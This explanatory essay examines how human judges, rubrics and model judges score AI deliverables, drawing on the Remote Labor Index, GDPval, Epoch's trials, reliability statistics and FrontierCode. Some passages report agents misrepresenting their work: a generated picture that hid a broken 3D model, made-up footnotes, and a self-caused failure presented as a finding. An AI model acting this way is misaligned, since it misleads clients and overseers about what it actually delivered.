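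The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but only after the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean check removes the main reason for that caution, the fear of a hidden mistake. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, which is hard to do from a file nobody can follow.

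The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to understand the work they submit. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why people study them. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and the organisers post every submission publicly under its authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

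Authors must also submit a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the main ideas. They may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper whose theorem Lean has verified could therefore still be rejected, much as METR's maintainers rejected code that worked.

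STOC has a practical reason for this, since researchers attend partly to hear about new work and ask questions, and a speaker who can't answer is no use to them. But the video is a rough measure of understanding. A nervous expert may give a worse talk than a fluent author who has rehearsed an explanation written by a model, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, so some papers may get in without anyone checking whether their authors understand them. STOC describes all these rules as experiments.

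## Professional work judged by whether a client would accept it

A program can check every step of a formal proof, but much professional work can't be checked this way. One freelance job was to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a company called Skyline Tree Services. The video had to fit a supplied voiceover, explain how the company cares for trees and make viewers trust the company. A program could reject versions that were the wrong length or lacked the voiceover, but no fixed test could show that a version was good enough for a client to pay for.

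The job comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where many requirements are hard to put into words. They therefore had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the whole deliverable.

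### How the judges decide

Most of the projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of past work for an average of $41. Each project consists of the brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's deliverable. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5, and charging a median of $200. The work includes 3D models, architectural drawings, videos, music, games and data analysis.

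The agent gets the brief and the files, and has to deliver finished work without asking any questions. A judge then compares its work with the professional's and picks one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
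3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

A majority of three judges decides each project's rating. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. It is an acceptance rate that uses the professional's work as the reference solution.

Judges have to forgive small flaws or unimportant omissions in the AI's version if the professional's version has the same ones. But they may stop and fail the project as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, so such a flaw works much like a blocking criterion in a rubric. A review took 11.4 minutes on average, and judges agreed with each other about 94 per cent of the time.

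Unlike METR's maintainers, these judges know which version a person made, and their training covers faults common in AI work. The Index also has no counterpart to METR's human baseline, because its only human work is the reference itself. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail to match the first on some projects, but nobody knows how many.

### Six projects out of 240

When the Index came out in October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that there were 40 judges.

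Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the judges had accepted. To look for wrong rejections, they re-judged work from 50 randomly chosen projects and found none, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8 per cent. That is more than twice the best score, so on that check alone, the true acceptance rate for Manus could have been around 8 per cent.

A difference of one or two projects does not establish which agent was better, so the judges also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose the one closer to being acceptable. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Based on those ratings, judges would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64 per cent of the time. Such comparisons can show progress among agents that almost never succeed.

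Many of the failures were crude. In a sample of roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6 per cent of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8 per cent had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. A deliverable could have several of these faults. Some videos were far too short, including one that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A program could have caught a video that short or a file that didn't open. It would have had more trouble with the web games that worked but looked amateurish, which are the closest parallel here to the working code that METR's maintainers rejected.

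The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and built interactive charts at least as well as the professionals had.

The automation rate is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do, because it depends on which projects were included. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which makes the Index harder than the freelance market as a whole. They also left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, which probably makes the Index easier.

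### From 2.5 to 15.8 per cent

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8 per cent (38 projects), which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports for Claude Fable 5. It gives 8.3 per cent (20 projects) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent (15 projects) for GPT-5.5. The previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed ten projects. Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give Fable 5 a slightly higher score because the first published figure was 16.1 per cent of the 218 projects judged by then.

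The leaderboard gives no margins of error. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95 per cent interval is about 12 to 21 per cent for Fable 5 and 1 to 5 per cent for Manus at launch. The rise is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Better models may not account for all of the rise, because the agents' working conditions had also improved. At launch, sessions on the researchers' own desktop system ended after an hour by default, and Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little of the relevant software came preinstalled. Agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and none reached the $30 limit, so the budget was not the constraint.

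In July, each agent had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, plus a powerful graphics chip if the job needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it found no more problems or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

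Nobody has published a rerun of the launch models under the new conditions, so the two causes are hard to separate, but there are some clues. The Index's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had already introduced longer time limits and more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5. That model still scored only 3.75 per cent. In the same July setup, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety had set both budgets so that agents would seldom reach them, so most of the difference is probably due to the model.

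Fable 5 still failed on more than 80% of projects, though its failures were often less obvious than those of the 2025 agents. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the small claws holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety considered the design unprofessional.

GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign had a more serious problem. The client had asked for photorealistic pictures of the new room, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one, but it made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, but a client who opened the model would have found that it didn't contain the room in the picture.

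The three models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer, so METR's method of expressing ability as a time horizon doesn't suit this benchmark. Agents can fail at music transcription that a professional would finish quickly, yet complete some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has no newer human-judged figure. It lists Fable 5 first and has no scores for later models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

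### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, which came out a month before the Index, also has experts compare AI work with a professional's, but models score far higher on it. OpenAI chose 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks, making 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation in Excel. The model is given a price list but has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quotation must follow. People took seven hours per task on average.

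Expert judges then compare the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the experts who helped design the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human work in nearly every sector. OpenAI's own models went from winning about 10 per cent of comparisons to about 35 per cent in a year.

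As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest human-judged score that Brand and Burnham could find. Judges preferred its work in 60 per cent of comparisons and called another 14 per cent ties, or 74 per cent combined. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won 50 per cent and tied 21 per cent, or 71 per cent combined. Counting ties as successes therefore narrows the gap between the two models from 10 percentage points to 3.

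Two other series of scores have similar names. GDPval-AA, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has a language model compare AI systems' outputs with each other. It includes no human work, so its ratings can't show how often a model matches a professional. OpenAI has developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2. It is unclear whether people or a model judged that work, and the tasks differ, so the gain can't be added to the earlier human-judged scores.

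### One model, 71 per cent and 2.5 per cent

Human judges scored GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks. It matched or beat the professional in 71 per cent of GDPval comparisons but only 2.5 per cent of Index projects. This gap can't be explained by one benchmark having tested better models, although the Index used a lower reasoning setting.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them for the benchmark |
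| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, drawings, games | Text, spreadsheets, slides, documents |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Do judges know which work is human? | Yes | No |
| What the AI's work must do | Match the professional's and be acceptable to a reasonable client | Be at least as good as the professional's in an expert's opinion |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% (medium reasoning) | 71% (highest reasoning) |

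The type of work is probably the main reason. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while the Index excludes content writing and concentrates on work that people have to see or hear. Software adds to the difference, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops that the Index's agents use, and the agents have to use less capable alternatives. When an agent uses a separate video generator, its work also has that generator's faults, such as garbled lettering.

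Length by itself probably explains little. The average Index project takes a person four times as long, but agents did no worse on the longer projects within the Index.

The benchmarks also define success differently. An expert choosing between two quotations for medical equipment may prefer the neater one even if both omit a required standard and neither could go to the customer. The Index's judges must consider whether a client would accept the work. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how either benchmark gets experts to think like a paying customer rather than react to superficial qualities. The Index does at least train its judges to take the client's point of view.

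The Index may be stricter than a real client in one respect, because its scale has no rating for work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable. Someone who paid a freelancer $200 for a logo might accept a slightly plainer one for $5.

Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. To isolate the effect of the bar, GDPval's experts could judge the same outputs again using the Index's client question.

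### A 65 per cent average and no finished task

Even GDPval's high scores don't mean that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham, who work with the research group Epoch AI, object that the tasks in both benchmarks are too self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions, everything it needs and nothing irrelevant. An employee usually has to find the right files, know the company's policies and ask what the boss really wants. This objection matters less for the Index, since a freelancer normally knows little about the client's business. Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached the top of these benchmarks, people would delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, but would still have jobs.

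In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from the organisation's own work and asked whether he would use the results. He wouldn't have used any of them. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site worked, but its predictions were very different from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.

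Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale that October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Six models each got roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

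In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65 per cent of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet if a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

The models also tended to miss the items that mattered most. They could suggest promising research directions, but had more trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

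Fable 5.1's trouble with graphic design was closer to a matter of taste. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, it packed so much information into one chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer had made a simple, clean chart for the same task.

The finding that no task was done well enough depends partly on which tasks Hong and colleagues kept. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If they had kept it, the best model would probably have had at least one success. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what models still can't do, but models will keep failing a test that drops each task once a model masters it.

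"Rejected or revised" is also a demanding standard for a first attempt. Ho mentions that his own articles usually get a lot of comments from colleagues, so a human draft might often need revision too. The study shows that people still had to check and correct the models' work, but Hong and colleagues don't report how employees' first drafts would score on the same rubric, so we can't tell how much more correction the models' work needed.

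Newer models haven't changed the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but neither met the standard for an employee.

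## How reliable human judges are

Acceptance rates depend on human judges, who don't always agree. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of human fixes that their own projects had merged years earlier. Judges for the Remote Labor Index agreed about 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability. They rejected nearly everything, and two judges who do that will usually agree even if neither looks at the work.

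### Agreement by chance

Suppose two judges each reject 97 per cent of deliverables, chosen at random. They both reject 94.09 per cent (0.97 × 0.97) and both accept 0.09 per cent (0.03 × 0.03), so they agree 94.2 per cent of the time by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far the judges got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

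The table applies the formula to 1,000 deliverables, of which each judge accepts 30.

| Overlap between the two sets of 30 | Both accept | Judges disagree | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces | 1 | 58 | 94.2% | 0 |
| Half | 15 | 30 | 97.0% | 0.48 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Raw agreement differs by less than 6 points between judges who guess and judges who agree on everything.

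### The Index's 94.4 per cent

Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions until judges agreed at least 85 per cent of the time on a random subset of projects. Agreement under the final version was 94.4 per cent. Their account gives no formula for this figure and no correction for chance. Scale AI adds only that the agreement comes from "using a majority vote from three independent evaluators", which could mean several things.

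When three judges each accept or reject a deliverable, any disagreement is a two-to-one split. The rate of splits implied by the Index's 94.4 per cent figure therefore depends on what that figure counts. The table also gives estimates of kappa, which assume that a majority of judges accepted 1.75 per cent of deliverables, the average automation rate of the six agents at launch. Kappa is higher if most of those acceptances were unanimous.

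| What the 94.4% might be | Deliverables on which judges split | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliverables on which all three agreed | 5.6% | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Average agreement between two judges | 8.4% | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Average agreement between a judge and the majority | 16.8% | 0.03 to 0.18 |

These are rough estimates, because the researchers' audit may have removed some accepted work before they published the rates. Even so, the judges seem to have split on at least three times as many deliverables as they accepted. In most of those splits, one judge must have voted to accept work that the other two rejected.

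The 94.4 per cent agreement rate is good evidence that a second judge would usually confirm a rejection, but weak evidence that judges agree on which few deliverables should pass. Because the leaderboard depends on those few, the audit of every accepted deliverable supports the scores more than the agreement rate does.

Judges comparing two AI deliverables chose from three possible answers and agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. That gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.36, although judges picked opposite winners only 5.9 per cent of the time.

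Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work improves and its faults become harder to see. But if agreement stayed at 94.4 per cent, it would be much stronger evidence that judges are reliable than it was at launch. Two judges who agreed that often and each accepted 15.8 per cent of deliverables, Claude Fable 5's rate, would have a kappa of about 0.79. The leaderboard still shows the original figure, so it is unclear whether agreement has fallen.

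### When kappa is hard to interpret

A low kappa doesn't prove that judges are careless. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students checked whether GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights included the four steps of the court's legal test. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 checks, and pairs of students agreed 97 per cent of the time on average, yet kappa was 0.14.

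The model rarely left out a step, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Raina and colleagues therefore reasonably treat the low kappa as an artefact, but with so few omissions, the data can't show how well the students would have spotted one.

*LP-Eval* (2026) has the same problem, with only 5 invalid items among 200 AI-written legal propositions. It uses a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, and reports 0.96. But AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that would give 0.94 to the two judges who guessed at random. A better solution would be to give judges a more even mix of good and bad work.

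Definitions of agreement vary too. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports 96.0 per cent "majority agreement", the share of items on which at least two of three annotators chose the same label. With only two labels, this figure would always be 100 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with any number of judges, was 0.615, which the paper calls reasonably good. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), in which legal experts assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act, reports a slightly higher alpha, 0.651, but describes it as too low for strong conclusions.

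### Who the judge is

Judges who agree with each other may still disagree with a different group. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) rescored machine and human translations from the 2020 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Professional translators marked the errors in each segment, which is roughly a sentence. A major error took 5 points off the score, and most minor ones took off 1. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers separately rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The competition's own ratings for Chinese to English came from crowd workers who compared each translation with a human reference.

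The table shows how five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations ranked under each method.

| Translation | Professionals marking errors | Professionals rating 0–6 | Crowd workers rating 0–6 | Competition's crowd ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not rated |
| Human B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 (last) |
| VolcTrans | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| THUNLP | 7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DiDi NLP | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

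The crowd workers and professionals rated on the same 0 to 6 scale, so expertise probably explains most of the difference between them, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers gave one. The professionals ranked the systems almost identically whether they marked errors or gave an overall rating, so who the judges were mattered more for ranking whole systems than which of these methods they used. The professionals' two methods agreed much less on individual segments.

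Crowd workers may have favoured literal translations because such translations are easier to check. Linguists wrote one of the English-to-German translations as a deliberately free paraphrase. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it fifth, and the competition's raters, who were researchers and translators, ranked it last.

Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Most of them matched the experts' ranking of machine systems better than the competition's human ratings did, so a program can substitute for an expert better than an untrained person can. But the metrics did badly when human translations were included, so a metric that ranks machine systems well can still misjudge how they compare with human translators. The metrics' average rank correlation with the experts fell from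 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

Developers now train metrics to predict the scores that human error marking produces, as Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) did at Google in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Finding the exact errors is harder than predicting a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that in WMT's 2025 competition, the best automatic systems scored 9 to 13 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Human annotators scored 47 per cent, so they too often differed about what was wrong and where. According to the same paper, people find more errors when they revise a program's markings than when they start from scratch, and they are more consistent when they mark two translations side by side.

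### Length, formatting, confidence and agreement

Some preferences are common to most judges. On public preference leaderboards, or arenas, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They modelled each vote as

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style effects

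where each style effect is a weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. Ranking models by strength alone estimates how they would do if their answers had the same style. The leaderboard Arena.ai has shown a ranking of this kind by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), with corrections for length, headers, lists and bold text.

In the French votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11 per cent higher odds of winning, after allowing for length and the other measured features. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to 52.6 per cent. The odds rose by 8.3 per cent for the same increase in length and by 16.8 per cent for the same increase in variety of vocabulary. The separate figures for bold text and length are uncertain because longer answers tend to contain more bold text, but variety of vocabulary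 is nearly unrelated to length. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting.

Small effects can add up to large changes in rank. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on its own style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

Correcting the ranking for formatting does not clearly improve it. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and corrected rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The correction slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though every difference was within the margin of error. Clear headings may help readers, and better models may use them more. If so, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias.

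An experiment could separate the effects of formatting and content by changing only the formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a very small test in which two people each chose between formatted and plain answers in 30 pairs. They preferred the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance.

Votes may also reflect how little effort people put in. *compar:IA* (2026), the arena's own account, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and that a faster response may seem more reliable. Bold text was much less strongly associated with votes in multi-turn conversations (3.1 per cent) than in single-turn ones (15.8 per cent). But users choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make them more careful.

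Confident wording can also mislead people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on answers that sounded certain. The study measured whether people relied on an answer, not how they would score it, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

The evidence on whether human judges favour agreeable answers is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to score how far answers in three human preference datasets validated what the user had said. In Chatbot Arena votes, people preferred the more validating answer in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from crowd workers, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people across five countries.

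Cases where the user is wrong are more informative about judges' bias towards validation, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a mistake. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less validation. The bias therefore depends on who the judges are and what researchers ask them to do.

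Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave participants one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy opinions or get help with emails. In a separate test, which participants didn't see, the versions were challenged on factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 8.7 per cent for one told to agree. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but because they hadn't seen its factual answers, they were reacting to its manner rather than knowingly choosing wrong answers.

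### Experts with different standards

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages, using a detailed rubric after a 90-minute training session. Their reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated. They disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

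Raters agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of responses a 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2. Each applied a consistent standard, so more careful rating wouldn't have made their scores agree.

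*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines physicians' verdicts in OpenAI's medical benchmark. It attributes only 2.4 per cent of the variation to differences between individual physicians and 81.8 per cent to the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

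Programmers disagree about code too. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), raters judging whether 115 patches were valid were unanimous on 81 and had to discuss the other 34.

### What averaging removes

Using several judges reduces errors they make independently. Suppose an agent completes no projects, but each judge wrongly accepts 3 per cent of its work. A single judge would give it an automation rate of 3 per cent, higher than the best agent's when the Index came out. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority of three would accept about 0.3 per cent.

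Taking a majority vote doesn't help if all the judges miss the same fault. Three judges would do this if they all looked only at the picture in GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign. Likewise, collecting more votes in an arena gives a more precise measure of the public's preference for bold text but doesn't reduce that preference.

For ratings on a scale, a standard formula predicts the reliability of an average. If one judge's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* judges has a reliability of

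*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The psychiatrists' overall reliability was 0.269, so the formula gives 0.525 for the average of all three, as Jafari and colleagues report. Ten similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.79, but that figure would mean only that another ten from the same population would produce similar averages. If one psychiatrist gives a 2 and another gives a 4 because they disagree on principle, their average is 3, a score neither would defend, and a panel with more members like the first would give a lower score.

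Averaging judges' scores also can't help much when the outputs differ little on the quality being judged. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. Averaging their ratings raised estimated reliability from 0.20–0.26 to 0.79–0.84 on most scales, but only from 0.03 to 0.30 on one. That scale measured how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change, and the simulated clients hardly resisted.

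### Other remedies

Blinding should prevent judges from favouring people or machines. METR used it with its maintainers and Freitag and colleagues with their translators, but neither measured how much difference it made. The evidence for shuffling the order is better. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests models in role-play, judges chose the option labelled B in 43.6 per cent of comparisons and A in 39.2 per cent. Assigning the labels at random cancels out such a preference over many comparisons.

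A reference solution gives judges a common standard, but they may mark down good work because it differs from the reference. WMT's crowd workers compared the Chinese-to-English translations with a reference, and their ranking was roughly the reverse of the experts'. The crowd workers' lack of expertise may have been the main cause, so this result doesn't settle whether the reference made their judgments worse.

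Some evidence supports making judges give structured reasons. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between legal experts about correctness rose by 11 per cent when they scored each point in an answer separately. SocialArena gave its judges detailed criteria and required a reason for every choice, and they chose the longer answer only 51 per cent of the time. However, the answers were short and typically differed by just three tokens (words or parts of words), so length had little chance to matter. The psychiatrists still disagreed despite their detailed rubric, presumably because they differed about what good care requires.

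Mixing human work in with AI outputs can expose judges' errors, though it doesn't make the judges more accurate. The WMT crowd workers' ranking might have looked plausible if it hadn't put a professional human translation last. Human work mainly exposes judges who are too strict, as it did in METR's study. Detecting lenient judges requires work with known faults, such as the deliberately faulty patches from the SWE-ABS audit.

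## Written criteria and model judges in place of reviewers

Every new model needs a new round of human review, and for difficult work the reviewers must be experts. Several groups have tried to get similar verdicts for roughly the cost of running a test. Some have reviewers write down in advance what they would check, so that programs and language models can apply those criteria to any number of outputs. Others leave the whole review to a language model.

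### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the scoring criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

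The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to work out everything else from the code, as a new human contributor would.

Each task has its own rubric. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would insist on them before merging. These cover correct behaviour and sometimes other matters, such as speed or how much of the code the patch touches. The other criteria, such as readability, affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

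A model's score is therefore usually lower than the share of its patches that pass. Suppose 20 per cent of its patches clear every blocking criterion, and those patches score 67 per cent on average. The model's score is 13.4 per cent (0.20 × 0.67), but the 20 per cent is closer to an acceptance rate. Cognition calculates both figures and uses scores for its headline results.

| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it | Does a model take part? |
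|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests on the patch | No |
| Correct behaviour, on tasks with many valid solutions | Adapts the tests to the patch, then runs them | Yes |
| Existing features, build and formatting | Runs a command that must finish without an error | No |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | No |
| Scope of the change | Limits the files and lines that the patch may change | Sometimes |
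| Code quality | Scores the patch against written instructions | Yes |

Several of these checks look for faults that ordinary benchmark tests miss. In METR's August study, all four changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. FrontierCode runs the agent's tests on the code from before the fix, and a test that passes there can't be checking the fix. But this check is easy to satisfy. If a task asks for a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test doesn't check what the function does.

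The limits on scope address surplus code. They can list the files a patch may change or cap the number of lines, and a model can check that a change stays inside one function. A cap on lines could also reject a valid but long solution.

Adapting the tests can fix wrong failures like the one in the pylint task, which was caused by the name of a helper function. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model edit the tests or the application code so that such names match, then runs the tests as usual. The risk is that the model might edit out what a test was meant to catch. Lu and colleagues don't give an error rate for the tool.

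### A warning that prints correctly and scores zero

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants a single new function, LOG_WARNING, to handle all of them. The function must send warnings to standard error (the channel programs use for error messages), whether or not the user has asked for detailed output. It must also add the prefix "warning:" itself.

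Calling LOG_WARNING for each line of a multi-line warning would repeat the prefix, so the maintainer wants one call that contains the whole message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so both versions would pass a test of the program's output.

The difference would matter if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a log file. The first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. A single function is useful largely because it avoids such problems. The maintainer made the single call a blocking criterion, so Opus's patch scores zero.

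Another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied up the extra lines later, or asked for the change in a comment. The task description requires the function for every warning message but doesn't mention multi-line messages. A rubric applies one maintainer's standard to every patch, which makes the scores more consistent than fresh reviews would be, but it doesn't show whether other maintainers would set the same standard.

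### Checking the rubrics

Only work with known faults can expose a lenient judge. For every task, FrontierCode tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to pass, and Devin looks for further loopholes. FrontierCode also tests a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it, and four more solutions of varying quality, to check that better work scores higher. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random subset themselves.

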